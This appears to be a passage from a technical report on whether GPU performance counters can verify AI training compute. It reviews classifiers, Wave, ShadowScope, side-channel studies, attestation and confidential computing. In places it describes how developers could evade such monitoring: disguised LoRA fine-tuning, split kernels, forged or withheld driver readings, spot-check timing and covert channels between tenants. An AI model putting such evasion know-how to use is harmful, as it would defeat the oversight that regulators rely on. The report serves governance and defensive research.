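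The team deliberately chose configurations that might be hard to classify, so the 35% is not a false-alarm rate for a real data centre. The language models were versions of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, and the comparison used models trained in a 32-bit format. Developers now usually train large models in 16-bit or smaller formats, which use fewer bytes and allow faster arithmetic. Someone would have to repeat the sweep with current models and formats to learn how much the ranges overlap today.

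Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a verifier has to look at patterns over time. This is true if the verifier's rule uses only average arithmetic intensity. But a verifier can record the restricted counters over time too, so the conclusion is not an argument against using them. For example, a prompt-processing server and a training cluster might have the same average tensor activity, while the cluster's activity drops at regular intervals as it updates its weights and exchanges gradients.

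Arithmetic intensity could still work as a first filter. In the sweep, 185 of the 286 configurations fell outside the training range, and a verifier could give those less attention. An evader could get past the filter by training in very small batches, which lowers the intensity. But this also leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, which would be very expensive for a large training run.

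### Wave: checking the size of a model

DCGM reports averages over everything a GPU does during an interval. Nsight Compute's counts for individual kernels support a more detailed check. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for inference, not training, that uses hardware counters to check claims about a model's size without access to its weights.

The idea works because a model's dimensions determine how much data its kernels have to load. At the start of each attention layer, for example, the model multiplies its input by three sets of weights. In the standard design with a hidden size of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, those weights take up about 101 MB. With half the hidden size, they take up a quarter as much. A verifier can narrow down the model's possible dimensions by comparing the bytes the kernel loaded with the amounts that different dimensions would require in theory.

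The code released with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains two kinds of test. One checks that a model is at least a certain size. A customer who pays a cloud company for a large model might want to know that the company has not secretly substituted a smaller one. The software searches for a model below the promised size that would fit the observed counts, and if it finds one, the company's claim fails the test. The other kind checks that a model is no more than a certain size, which is closer to what a regulator might want. For this test, the team also simulated an evader who splits the model's large matrix multiplications into smaller ones to make the model appear smaller.

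In both tests, the team set the claimed limit 25% below or above the model's actual size and checked whether Wave's result was correct. The tests of the minimum used several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, with counters recorded on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. Each recording covered only two generated tokens. The tests of the maximum used recordings of one unsplit model, three models with every layer split, and ten with one to five layers split at random. The hidden size was 1,024, far smaller than in current large models. The tests cover a relevant kind of evasion, but on a very small scale, and they provide little evidence about errors smaller than 25%.

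Rahman and Tajdari say Wave has an accuracy of 87 to 93% and an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%. The instructions for Wave's code give neither figure. Rahman and Tajdari also describe the task as separating families of inference workload, whereas the tests in the code concern limits on model size. Their reference list gives the paper a different title, which mentions "workload-aware verification". The accuracy figure should therefore not be quoted as Wave's success rate at checking model size unless the paper confirms it.

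The overhead figure is more plausible, since Nsight Compute has to rerun each kernel to collect this many counters. It is also easier to check, because the code includes a script that times inference with and without profiling, along with the team's results for all three GPUs.

If the figure is correct, Wave is too slow for continuous monitoring but probably fast enough for spot checks. A token that normally takes 4.8 milliseconds would take up to about a quarter of a second, and a check needs only two tokens, plus the time to start the profiler. But the operator would know about the check and could run the declared model during it and a different one afterwards. A verifier would have to combine spot checks with a continuous reading that would reveal a change, such as DCGM's averages.

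### ShadowScope: checking that a program is unchanged

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses counters to detect tampering with a GPU program. It records the counts from a trusted run, checks that later runs produce a similar pattern, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. It adds small marker functions before and after each kernel to line up the recordings.

In tests on two NVIDIA GPUs, ShadowScope detected an average of 95 to 100% of four kinds of attack, with average false-alarm rates of 2 to 9%. One attack skipped layers of a neural network, which left a visible gap in the counts. The highest false-alarm rate for a single program was 25%. The researchers blame slow counter sampling, because some kernels finished before the system had taken 20 readings.

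None of the attacks involved hidden training, so these rates don't measure how often a verifier would catch it. But a verifier might be able to use the method to check a declaration. The developer would run the declared program under supervision, and the verifier would compare later readings with those recorded during that run. The developer would have to accept the marker functions, and the verifier would need a new recording whenever the program changed, which could be often in a research laboratory. Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version that does the comparison inside the chip, with an average slowdown of 4.6%, but GPU makers would have to change their hardware to support it.

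### Would the extra counters catch more training?

Neither Wave nor ShadowScope measures how much restricted counters add to the detection of training. Rahman and Tajdari write that tensor-core activity and NVLink throughput would provide additional signal, which is very likely true, but all their experiments used the nine unprivileged readings. They discuss one study that used hardware counters to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining and another that combined NVML readings with performance counters to estimate GPU reliability, but neither study set out to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari don't mention any published comparison of training detection with and without the restricted counters.

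Another team could make this comparison without much difficulty by rerunning Rahman and Tajdari's published workloads, recording the restricted counters alongside the unprivileged readings, and training one classifier on each set of readings and a third on both. The results for ordinary training would matter least, because the existing classifier already classifies most of it correctly. The results would matter more for disguises that the classifier has not seen, servers that mainly process prompts, and inference for many simultaneous users, which the team would have to add to the collection.

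The gain from NVLink counters may well be smallest where classification from unprivileged readings is weakest. The classifier's weakest result, 42.6%, was for disguised fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. On one GPU, LoRA produces no NVLink traffic. On several GPUs, an add-on with 20 million parameters has only 40 MB of gradients. In a ring of eight, each GPU would send about 70 MB per step, compared with 28 GB for training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

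The difference in arithmetic is also smaller. Because the original weights are fixed, the program doesn't need to calculate gradients for them, so a training step takes about twice as much arithmetic as inference on the same input instead of three times. The evader in those tests also mixed the fine-tuning with a lot of ordinary inference. A tensor counter would record the extra arithmetic, but the verifier couldn't tell that it was extra without knowing how many tokens the inference had processed.

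## What are the security costs of granting access?

If a host gives access to the restricted counters, one tenant may be able to spy on another, and the verifier's software may gain more control over the machine than it needs. The verifier may also learn a developer's trade secrets, and its measurements can interrupt the host's own monitoring. Giving a customer exclusive use of the hardware largely removes the risk of tenants spying on each other, but does little about the other problems.

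### Spying over NVLink

The 2018 attack that led NVIDIA to restrict the counters worked only when the spy and the victim shared a GPU. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) showed in *NVBleed* that a spy on a neighbouring GPU can also learn a lot if the same NVLink connections carry both programs' data. They tested two older systems, a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s.

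The team examined 14 NVLink counters. Some count only the reader's own traffic, but those with "total" in their names include the traffic of every program on a shared link. The "total" counters show roughly how much data the victim moves and in which direction. They also give a separate figure for each link if the reader turns off a setting that adds the links' figures together.

| What the spy inferred | Where the spy ran | F1 score |
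|---|---|---|
| Which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs the victim was running | Another GPU in the same system | Up to 97.8% |
| Which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering | Another GPU in the same system | Up to 91.6% |
| Which animated character the victim was rendering | Another virtual machine | Over 88% |

The F1 score combines precision with recall. Guessing among 50 characters would be right 2% of the time, so these are strong results. However, the spy was recognising things it had already recorded, and none of the victims was training a large language model.

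Within one system, a spy can estimate how much a victim is sending without reading the counters, because its own transfers slow down when the links are busy. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on this delay in that setting because they could not assume that an ordinary user would have access to the counters.

Across virtual machines, the spy and the victim could not slow each other's transfers, so the spy needed the counters. Zhang and colleagues point out that the big clouds let customers install any version of the GPU driver, so a spy can choose an old one that leaves the counters open. The spy may not even need an old driver, because a tenant with a whole GPU in a virtual machine usually administers its own driver and can open the counters itself. The victim's driver settings can't prevent this, so NVIDIA's restriction offers little protection against a neighbour in another virtual machine.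 The victim has to rely on the host not to put strangers on linked GPUs.

The experiment doesn't show that any host does so, because Zhang and colleagues created both virtual machines themselves, inside a single instance they rented from Google. They report no response from NVIDIA.

The same leak would cause problems for an honest auditor. DCGM's NVLink metric is an average for the whole GPU, so on a server where two tenants share links, it would probably include some of the other tenant's traffic. The auditor would see data it should not see, and its estimate of the developer's traffic would be wrong.

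### What neighbours can learn without counters

Opening the counters adds to what neighbours can already find out by other means, which is quite a lot.

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that either may act on their own or must ask for approval first. Operators keep this setting private because an attacker would like to know which agents act without asking. A program on the same A100 inferred the setting with 94% balanced accuracy on the study's main measure, compared with 50% for guessing. It did this by timing its own work, without reading performance counters or NVML.

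The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the two possible settings and the agent's tasks and had recorded both settings in advance. Nobody else was using that part of the GPU, and the input strongly affects timing in that kind of model and software. The spying was also easy to notice, because the agent's median response time rose from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Reading a counter slows the victim far less, so counters may let an attacker spy unnoticed even where they reveal nothing that timing couldn't.

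Dividing a GPU with MIG doesn't close every such channel. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between MIG slices on the GH200, a module that joins a CPU to a Hopper GPU. The leak comes from how the hardware and driver move frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. A spy program only has to measure how soon its own data moves. It doesn't read the counters the hardware keeps for moving data, which are separate from the performance counters. Without superuser rights, the spy could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy, provided they used memory allocated through the operating system. A related leak let it estimate the length of a language model's prompt with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

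NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and because tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. They reply that their attack does not require victim and attacker to share an NVLink connection. This seems right, since the tenants affect each other through shared migration counters and a shared driver. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is stronger, because a prompt's length is much less sensitive than its text.

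Model structure can leak without counters too. *Leaky DNN*, an earlier attack summarised in the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), inferred the types and order of a neural network's layers from delays that occurred when a shared GPU switched between programs. *Energon* (2025) used only power and temperature readings, which can be read without special privileges, to classify language models by their number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts of a layer that relate the words of a text to one another). It reports 100% accuracy in predicting the number of heads in vision transformers.

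*Energon* recommends that GPU makers restrict power and temperature sensors to administrators and leave ordinary users with little more than utilisation and memory use. This would make verification harder for verifiers without administrator privileges. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, uses both power and temperature and would probably perform worse without them.

Together these results suggest that closing the counters only partly protects a tenant on a shared GPU, and that a developer with valuable secrets would do better not to share one. The results don't justify opening the counters to everyone, because passively reading them is easier than a timing attack and harder to detect. If the host gives access to only one auditor, the other tenants gain nothing unless someone takes over the auditor's account.

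### More power than the job needs

If a host grants a container CAP_SYS_ADMIN so that it can read the counters, instead of opening the counters for the whole machine, the container can also gain powers unrelated to them.

Linux separates containers with namespaces, which give each container its own view of files, processes and network connections. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers many of the operations that set up and change those views, such as joining other namespaces, so a program that holds it has some of the powers used to build its container. Other safeguards, such as limits on which devices the container can open, may still stop the program from escaping, but the host's security then depends on them.

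A container escape would be far more serious than anything in the side-channel experiments, which recovered facts about a workload such as the size of a layer or the identity of a program. Someone who controls the host can read the files and memory of every container on it, which could include a model's weights. They could also change the driver's setting to open the counters to all users. An escape is probably less likely than a side-channel leak on a busy shared GPU, but the host's operator should weigh severity as well as likelihood.

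CAP_SYS_ADMIN also gives an auditor more counter access than the host may want. According to *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's help page for the error a program receives when refused access, any user with CAP_SYS_ADMIN automatically has all of the driver's profiling capabilities. The host therefore could not use R610's profiler-context permission to limit the auditor to profiling its own programs. The same is true of CAP_PERFMON, although it gives much less power over the rest of the machine.

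On a shared server, this risk falls on the other tenants and the host. A developer's own cluster has no other tenants, but it holds the developer's most valuable files, so the developer has at least as much reason to refuse access as a cloud company does.

Auditors should also be wary of administrator rights. If the same monitoring software runs with these rights at several AI companies, anyone who tampers with one update could gain access to all of them. If weights leaked from a machine where the auditor had administrator rights, the developer would naturally suspect the auditor. Granting narrower permissions removes most of this problem.

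### What the verifier itself learns

Even if the counter readings are perfectly secure against outsiders, they reveal commercial secrets to the verifier along with the information it needs, such as how much computation the developer used. How much the verifier learns depends mainly on whether it sees averages for a whole GPU or counts for each kernel.

#### One-second averages

DCGM's averages reveal more than whether a workload is training. Tensor activity shows what share of the hardware's capacity the developer uses, which a competitor would like to know. If the readings show the repeating pattern of training steps, they also reveal how long each step takes.

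In simple cases, the averages reveal the size of the model. Suppose eight GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and exchange gradients in a ring. If an auditor divides an hour's NVLink traffic by the number of steps and gets 24.5 GB per GPU per step, it can calculate that the gradients take up 14 GB, which corresponds to 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

An auditor can infer the model's size from averaged counter readings only if they know how the developer has arranged the GPUs. In a very large run, developers combine several ways of dividing the weights and the data, and many different models would fit the same total. The averages for such a run therefore reveal less about the model's size, but they may still reveal something.

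Facts that seem harmless on their own can also combine. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the counters show a total of 10^26 operations and the verifier knows that the model has 500 billion parameters, the verifier can calculate that the developer trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation uses that smaller number. The developer may have agreed to disclose the total operations because a rule required it, without meaning to reveal the amount of training data.

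#### Counts for each kernel

Kernel-level data reveals much more. Wave confirms a model's declared dimensions from the bytes its kernels load, and a verifier that can do this can also narrow down dimensions the developer has not declared.

*InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a profile identifies the design of a neural network. The study ran 90 published designs from 21 families, including image classifiers and language models such as BERT and GPT, on two NVIDIA GPUs. An older NVIDIA profiler listed each kernel's name, number of calls and time taken, but not the order in which the kernels ran. A classifier identified the right design every time from the complete profile, and was almost as accurate with only the three most informative kernel features. Accuracy fell to 75% across different GPUs.

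This attack requires an unusual amount of access, because the attacker has to run the victim's model on a machine where ordinary users can profile programs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that not every cloud allows this. But an auditor who profiles a developer's program with permission has almost the same access, so the result is more relevant to disclosure to verifiers than to theft by strangers.

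The classifier chose from a list of public designs, so it could not have identified a company's unpublished design. An engineer could still learn something about such a design from the profile, because the names of standard kernels often indicate the kind of operation and the size of the blocks they work on. In the same tests, system readings such as power, temperature and clock speed helped the classifier less than the kernel data did. This is some evidence that coarser readings protect the developer, although the *Energon* results are a reason not to rely on it too much.

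Access to performance counters can put users' secrets at risk as well as the developer's. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The choice depends on the text, so each expert's workload reveals something about what a user wrote. They ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small model of this type, on an RTX A6000 and used an NVIDIA profiler to count the threads in one kernel of each expert. The thread counts perfectly matched the number of tokens sent to each expert.

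Such patterns let Ding and colleagues infer which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. They report success rates of 99.8% for inferring private inputs from health records and 92.8% for reconstructing a model's responses. Both figures also cover channels that use no counters, so neither measures what the counters leak. The health records were synthetic, and the spy had first recorded how the same model responds to known text. They also write that the profiler needs no root privileges, but reading the restricted counters does require them under NVIDIA's default settings.

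A real server handles many users' prompts together, which should make it much harder to extract any one of them. Still, a developer can't agree to reveal its customers' secrets as easily as its own. Profiling the model only on test prompts would avoid exposing customers' prompts, but the developer would then know when a test was taking place and could run something else the rest of the time.

| What a verifier could learn | One-second averages for a GPU | Counts for each kernel |
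|---|---|---|
| Total arithmetic | Yes, if it also knows the number format and clock speed | Only for the period it profiles |
| Length of a training step | Often | Yes |
| Size of the model | Sometimes, if it knows how the GPUs share the work | Often, from the bytes that kernels load |
| Type of architecture | Broad hints at most | Yes for known designs; partly for new ones |
| What users typed | Not demonstrated | Demonstrated for a small mixture-of-experts model |

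For checking compliance with a limit on total computation, the averages are clearly better because they are sufficient and disclose less than kernel-level counts. Kernel-level counts make more sense for checking a claim about the model itself, such as whether a cloud company is serving the model that a customer paid for. In that case, the model's size is often public already.

A host might try to limit disclosure by running the auditor's software in a container without a network connection and checking its output. That would stop ordinary copying, but two cooperating programs could still pass data through the leaks between tenants, forming what security researchers call a covert channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second between MIG slices on a GH200, with 1.5% errors. Zhang and colleagues reached about 70,000 bits per second over NVLink, with just under 5% errors.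 A GPU's entire DCGM record, at five 32-bit averages a second, needs only 160 bits per second, so either channel could carry it. The auditor would need an accomplice on the same hardware, which is another reason not to put other tenants there.

### Disruption to the host's monitoring

On hardware where DCGM and Nsight Compute conflict, a verifier who wants kernel-level counts has to interrupt the host's own monitoring.

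NVIDIA tells operators to coordinate with everyone who relies on DCGM before pausing it and to restart it afterwards. A pause affects every GPU that DCGM monitors. If an auditor profiled a server's eight GPUs one after another, for ten minutes each, all eight records would have an 80-minute gap. Profiling them all at once would reduce the gap to ten minutes.

During a pause, DCGM returns blank values rather than zeros, so monitoring software can distinguish a pause from an idle GPU as long as whatever stores the data doesn't convert blanks to zeros. A verifier can't tell from the blanks why someone paused the service. If the auditor causes some of the pauses, it should record when, or it will have trouble later telling them from the developer's.

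Overhead is a problem mainly for kernel-level counters, such as those in Wave, for which Rahman and Tajdari cite a slowdown of 13 to 54 times. Such a slowdown on a single GPU serving a model inconveniences a few users, but in a large training run it can delay the whole run, because GPUs that compute an update together have to wait for the slowest.

If an auditor profiles a two-second training step on one GPU in a cluster of 10,000, the step takes 26 to 108 seconds. If all the other GPUs wait, the cluster loses about 67 to 294 GPU-hours. For a run that lasts months, a single check like this is a small loss. Profiling five minutes of normal work would lose 150 times as much, or 10,000 to 44,000 GPU-hours, and few developers would agree to that regularly.

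The job could also fail, because a kernel waiting for data from another GPU might hang when Nsight Compute runs it alone. An auditor would be wise to try the procedure on a small copy of the job first, or ask the developer to save the job's progress beforehand.

Continuous averages cause far fewer of these problems, and on Hopper and newer GPUs the conflict with developer tools may disappear altogether.

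### How much of this matters for verification?

There is a good case that the risk of spying is small. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) rates the original flaw low. Every attack described above needs a program on the victim's machine or on hardware connected to it. The 2018 attack has nothing to measure when a tenant has a GPU to itself.

The need for local access protects a private cluster quite well. It protects a public cloud much less, because anyone who rents a GPU there has local access to some of its machines. The spy must still be co-located with the right victim. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research on practical ways to achieve this in clouds, but a spy targeting one particular company's training run would need both luck and patience.

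Giving each tenant exclusive use of a GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. In *NVBleed*, the spy and the victim used different GPUs, but the links between the GPUs still leaked information. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that tenants on separate GH200s in one machine can affect each other through a shared driver. A host that opens NVLink counters on a server with several tenants should therefore treat the whole server as shared.

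It isn't clear how far the NVLink result applies to current machines. In the servers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the links run directly from one GPU to another. Many newer systems route the traffic through a separate chip called NVSwitch, which the team left for future work. In those systems, each GPU has its own links to the switch, so its counters might show only its own data. But several tenants' data might pass through one switch, and heavy traffic from one tenant could delay another's. Someone needs to run the experiment on an H100 server with two tenants. Until then, hosts can avoid the risk by giving each tenant a whole server.

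Giving each tenant whole servers may not be enough where NVLink joins all the GPUs in a rack. The host would also have to check whether two tenants' servers are on the same NVLink network. NVIDIA says that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, which is the right policy, but a customer should ask its own host to confirm that it follows this policy.

Spying between tenants hardly matters for the largest training runs, because the developer occupies entire servers and often the entire cluster. The 2018 flaw is therefore a weak reason for such a developer to refuse access to counters. Two much stronger reasons are that the auditor's software might get too much control over machines that hold the weights, and that the readings might reveal more than the rule requires. Exclusive hardware solves neither problem, and both get worse as the model becomes more valuable.

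The table shows which costs remain when the auditor is the only outsider with access to the tenant's hardware.

| Cost | Tenant has a whole GPU | Tenant has a whole server | Tenant has a whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying through a shared GPU | None | None | None |
| Spying over NVLink | Demonstrated on older servers with direct links; untested with NVSwitch | Possible only if NVLink connects it to another tenant's server; untested | None |
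| Leaks through a shared driver | Possible between containers on one host | None | None |
| Too much power for the auditor's software | Endangers the tenant, its neighbours and the host | Endangers the tenant and, if the host runs the system, the host | Mainly endangers the developer's weights and code |
| Disclosure to the verifier | Remains | Remains | Remains, and can cover an entire training run |
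| Disruption | A pause can interrupt monitoring of other tenants' GPUs | A pause affects only the tenant's own server | One slow GPU can delay the whole run |

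## Can a verifier believe the readings it is given?

Being allowed to read a counter gives a verifier no reason to trust the number. A company that runs its own machines controls most of the software between the chip and the verifier, so it can withhold readings or replace them with false ones. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can prove that they are genuine and run NVIDIA's firmware, but NVIDIA's documentation describes no way for them to prove how much work they have done.

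### From the register to the verifier

Suppose a developer owns its data centre and a regulator wants to know how busy the tensor cores are. The reading passes through several intermediaries before it reaches the regulator.

| Step | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Register in the chip | Counts the cycles in which the tensor cores were active | NVIDIA designed it, but the developer's software can reset it |
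| GPU firmware | Runs the chip's internal processors and answers the driver | NVIDIA signs it; the developer installs the updates |
| Driver | Fetches the count | The developer |
| Monitoring service, such as DCGM | Turns counts into averages and stores them | The developer |
| Network | Carries the averages out of the building | The developer, at least inside the building |
| Verifier's computer | Analyses the averages | The verifier |

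O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that users can directly control and reset today's performance counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) add in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with administrator rights can also forge or suppress the counts, and that even the H100 has no sealed log, meaning a record that the owner cannot alter afterwards. Because they distrust the counters, they propose timing the GPU on set puzzles instead.

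The driver is probably the easiest place to interfere with the readings, because it is ordinary software on the developer's own computer. An altered driver could report half the real activity, and an altered monitoring service could resend last month's readings. Comparing NVML with DCGM and GPM would not expose an altered driver, since all three get their data through it.

Withholding readings takes even less effort. A developer can pause DCGM under the pretext of debugging or leave some GPUs out of the record. For example, a developer with 10,000 GPUs could send genuine readings from only 9,000 of them. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this kind of selective reporting, which a verifier can detect only with an independent list of the chips.

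The readings should be more trustworthy when a cloud company checks its customers. Rahman and Tajdari assume that such a customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, hypervisor or hardware. That assumption fits a customer in a container, but not one who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU. The host in that setup has no NVIDIA driver, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, so the customer controls the readings much as a developer with its own data centre does.

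### The view from inside a virtual machine

An auditor who is only a tenant has even less basis for trusting the readings. The hypervisor controls which devices are visible to a virtual machine. Unless the machine uses special protection, the hypervisor also has full access to the virtual machine's memory and to the GPU's, according to an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue. A dishonest host could change the auditor's software or its readings without leaving an obvious trace inside the virtual machine. The host also normally supplies the virtual machine's clock, which matters because many readings are rates per second.

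The auditor also sees only the GPUs that the host has assigned to it. An auditor in a neighbouring virtual machine could truthfully report that its own GPU was idle and know nothing about the other seven in the server.

### Three requirements

Rahman and Tajdari set out what the hardware would have to provide if the evader owned it:

1. **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor must get its values from a source that the owner cannot alter, such as a protected area within the GPU's firmware.
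2. **A signed channel.** The GPU must sign its readings with a key stored in hardware, so that nobody can substitute other readings on the way. Each signature must also cover a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. Otherwise the owner could save signed readings from an innocent job and send them again later.
3. **Secure boot of the monitor.** The hardware must check the monitoring software before running it. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

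A signature is of little use unless the path by which the GPU reads the counter is also protected. If someone alters a number before the GPU signs it, the verifier receives a false number with a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues note that the small security chips that store signing keys have the same limitation, since their output is only as trustworthy as their input.

GPUs on sale today have parts of all three.

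| Requirement | What already ships | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Firmware that runs only with NVIDIA's signature | A protected route from the counters to whatever signs the readings |
| Signed channel | A key in each GPU that signs reports on its identity and firmware | Signatures on the counter values |
| Secure boot of the monitor | Intel and AMD processors that can attest the software in a virtual machine | A monitor that both sides have approved |

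### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

Attestation on an NVIDIA GPU works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The GPU's firmware collects measurements of the GPU's own state and signs them together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and checks that the GPU's certificate comes from NVIDIA and is still valid.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

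Here, "measurement" refers to the GPU's configuration, not its workload. NVIDIA lists the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the chip at start-up and during operation, and the code that the driver loads onto the GPU. The state "during operation" does not include workload counter values, because each measurement has to match a published reference, and NVIDIA could not publish in advance how many cycles a particular customer's tensor cores will be active.

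NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier receives. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, including its model, its unique identity, the driver version and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None is a utilisation figure or a counter value. An optional entry identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips, which could help a verifier check which GPUs are wired together. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company's NVLink6 switch and some of its network cards also support attestation, but this covers the state of their hardware and software, not the traffic through them.

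GPU attestation also leaves out the kernel driver, where interference is easiest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and found that the GPU still passed. Someone replied that the GPU measures its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A driver that falsified readings could therefore run on a GPU that passes attestation. To rule that out, the verifier needs a separate attestation from the CPU that covers the operating system and the driver.

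An attestation can fail even when nobody has cheated. NVIDIA warns that a routine repair, which permanently turns off faulty memory channels in Hopper GPUs, changes the measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so the attestation fails. If a treaty treated every failure as a violation, some operators would be wrongly accused because they had repaired their GPUs.

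### Confidential computing switches the counters off

Confidential computing is meant for customers who do not trust the owner of the machine they rent. The CPU encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine. On Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU can join this protected area, called a trusted execution environment. The hypervisor then cannot read the memory of the virtual machine or the GPU. Data sent between the CPU and GPU is encrypted, and each end counts the messages, so resending an old message fails.

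This would suit an auditor well if NVIDIA did not also disable the performance counters. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the same reason as for the 2019 restriction, the risk of side-channel attacks. ACM Queue adds that the hardware blocks all the counters, so changing a driver setting should not restore them.

NVIDIA also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. The controller can normally report a GPU's temperature and performance counters over its own network connection, but in confidential mode it receives only anonymous information about the card's health.

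The mode that best protects a tenant therefore removes the tensor-core, DRAM and NVLink evidence. Power draw, memory in use and coarse utilisation may still be available inside the virtual machine, since Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list them among the disabled features. A verifier would have to test this before relying on it.

NVIDIA's confidential computing has a third setting besides on and off, called CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but lets developers use the counters. Attestation fails in this setting, according to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper. The GPU's attestation report does identify the setting, so a verifier could perhaps write its own rule to accept a GPU that fails for this reason alone. On a machine with only one tenant, the side channel that worried NVIDIA is a small risk. This may be the closest that current hardware comes to trustworthy counters, although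 NVIDIA intends the setting for development and the GPU still would not sign the counts.

The monitor would have to do the signing, inside a virtual machine that neither side can change. NVIDIA's configuration template for running a model on someone else's hardware shows how this might work. It turns off remote login, removes the administrator's command line and requires the model's owner to register a fingerprint of the whole software image. A key service releases the production keys only after the fingerprint is registered. A developer and a verifier could agree on an image that contains both the developer's job and the monitor. If the developer removed the monitor, the fingerprint would change and the job would not get its keys.

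With an approved image, the verifier might need the counters less, because it would know which software ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, working on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software and the data and code loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. This is stronger evidence than an average of tensor activity, but the auditor sees the developer's code and data unless someone automates the checks. The signed record also doesn't stop the developer from running other software on other machines.

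All of this depends on protections that NVIDIA designed to keep a customer's data private from its cloud provider. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and a hypervisor that cuts off the network or the power. That is reasonable for such a customer, but a developer that owns its data centre has physical access to the chips for years. Monfared and colleagues cite research that broke NVIDIA's confidential computing in practice at low cost, and a series of earlier attacks on the CPU features it relies on.

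Petrie and Aarne expect such software to be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break the protections. They do not expect it to withstand a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access, which a state would be under a treaty.

### Comparing the readings with a power meter

A verifier can also compare a reading with a measurement that does not pass through the driver. Rahman and Tajdari did this for power, on a desktop computer with one consumer GPU, an RTX 5080. A smart plug logged the whole computer's power once a second while they ran 49 workloads: an idle baseline, 12 ordinary jobs and 36 disguised ones. This gave them 13,571 pairs of readings, with the two readings in each pair typically less than a tenth of a second apart.

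For the idle baseline and the ordinary jobs, the best-fitting line was:

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power reported by NVML + 76 W

The typical error was 38 W. The slope was 0.97, meaning that wall power rose by 0.97 W for each extra watt NVML reported, which Rahman and Tajdari take as confirming that NVML tracks the GPU's power accurately. This is good evidence that NVML's figure is not badly wrong, but the match is less exact than the slope suggests. A power supply loses some of the electricity it draws as heat, so an accurate GPU reading should give a slope slightly above 1. Noise in the readings flattens a fitted line and may have lowered the slope here. Also, when the GPU was idle and drawing 22 W, the plug showed 48 W for the whole computer, but the line predicts 97 W.

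When the team included the disguised jobs, the slope rose to 1.50 and the error to 62 W. Four families of disguise put a heavy load on the CPU, which NVML does not record. In those runs the computer drew 180 to 230 W more than NVML reported for the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 W more for ordinary machine learning and scientific work.

These four families are weak support for Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion that a power meter would catch evasion that NVML misses, though the conclusion may be true. Without the meter, the classifier already detected 87% to 100% of each family on average, even when it had not been trained on that family. The power test left out the two families whose evader had studied the classifier, one of which was the hardest to detect. An honest job that prepares its data on the CPU could produce the same gap.

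Nobody falsified the NVML readings in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often a meter would expose a lie. A rough calculation gives some idea. Take a server with eight GPUs that each draw 600 W:

- If the operator reported all eight as idle, more than 4,000 W would be unaccounted for, and any meter would reveal it.
- If the operator took 5% off each reading, only 240 W would be missing. An error of 38 W per GPU, all in the same direction, comes to 304 W, so the verifier could not be sure that anything was wrong.

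Fans, CPUs and network cards would also add variation. Averaging over several hours would reduce only random errors, and a CPU can stay busy for an entire job, causing an error that averaging would not remove. A meter on a whole rack would make one GPU's false readings even harder to notice.

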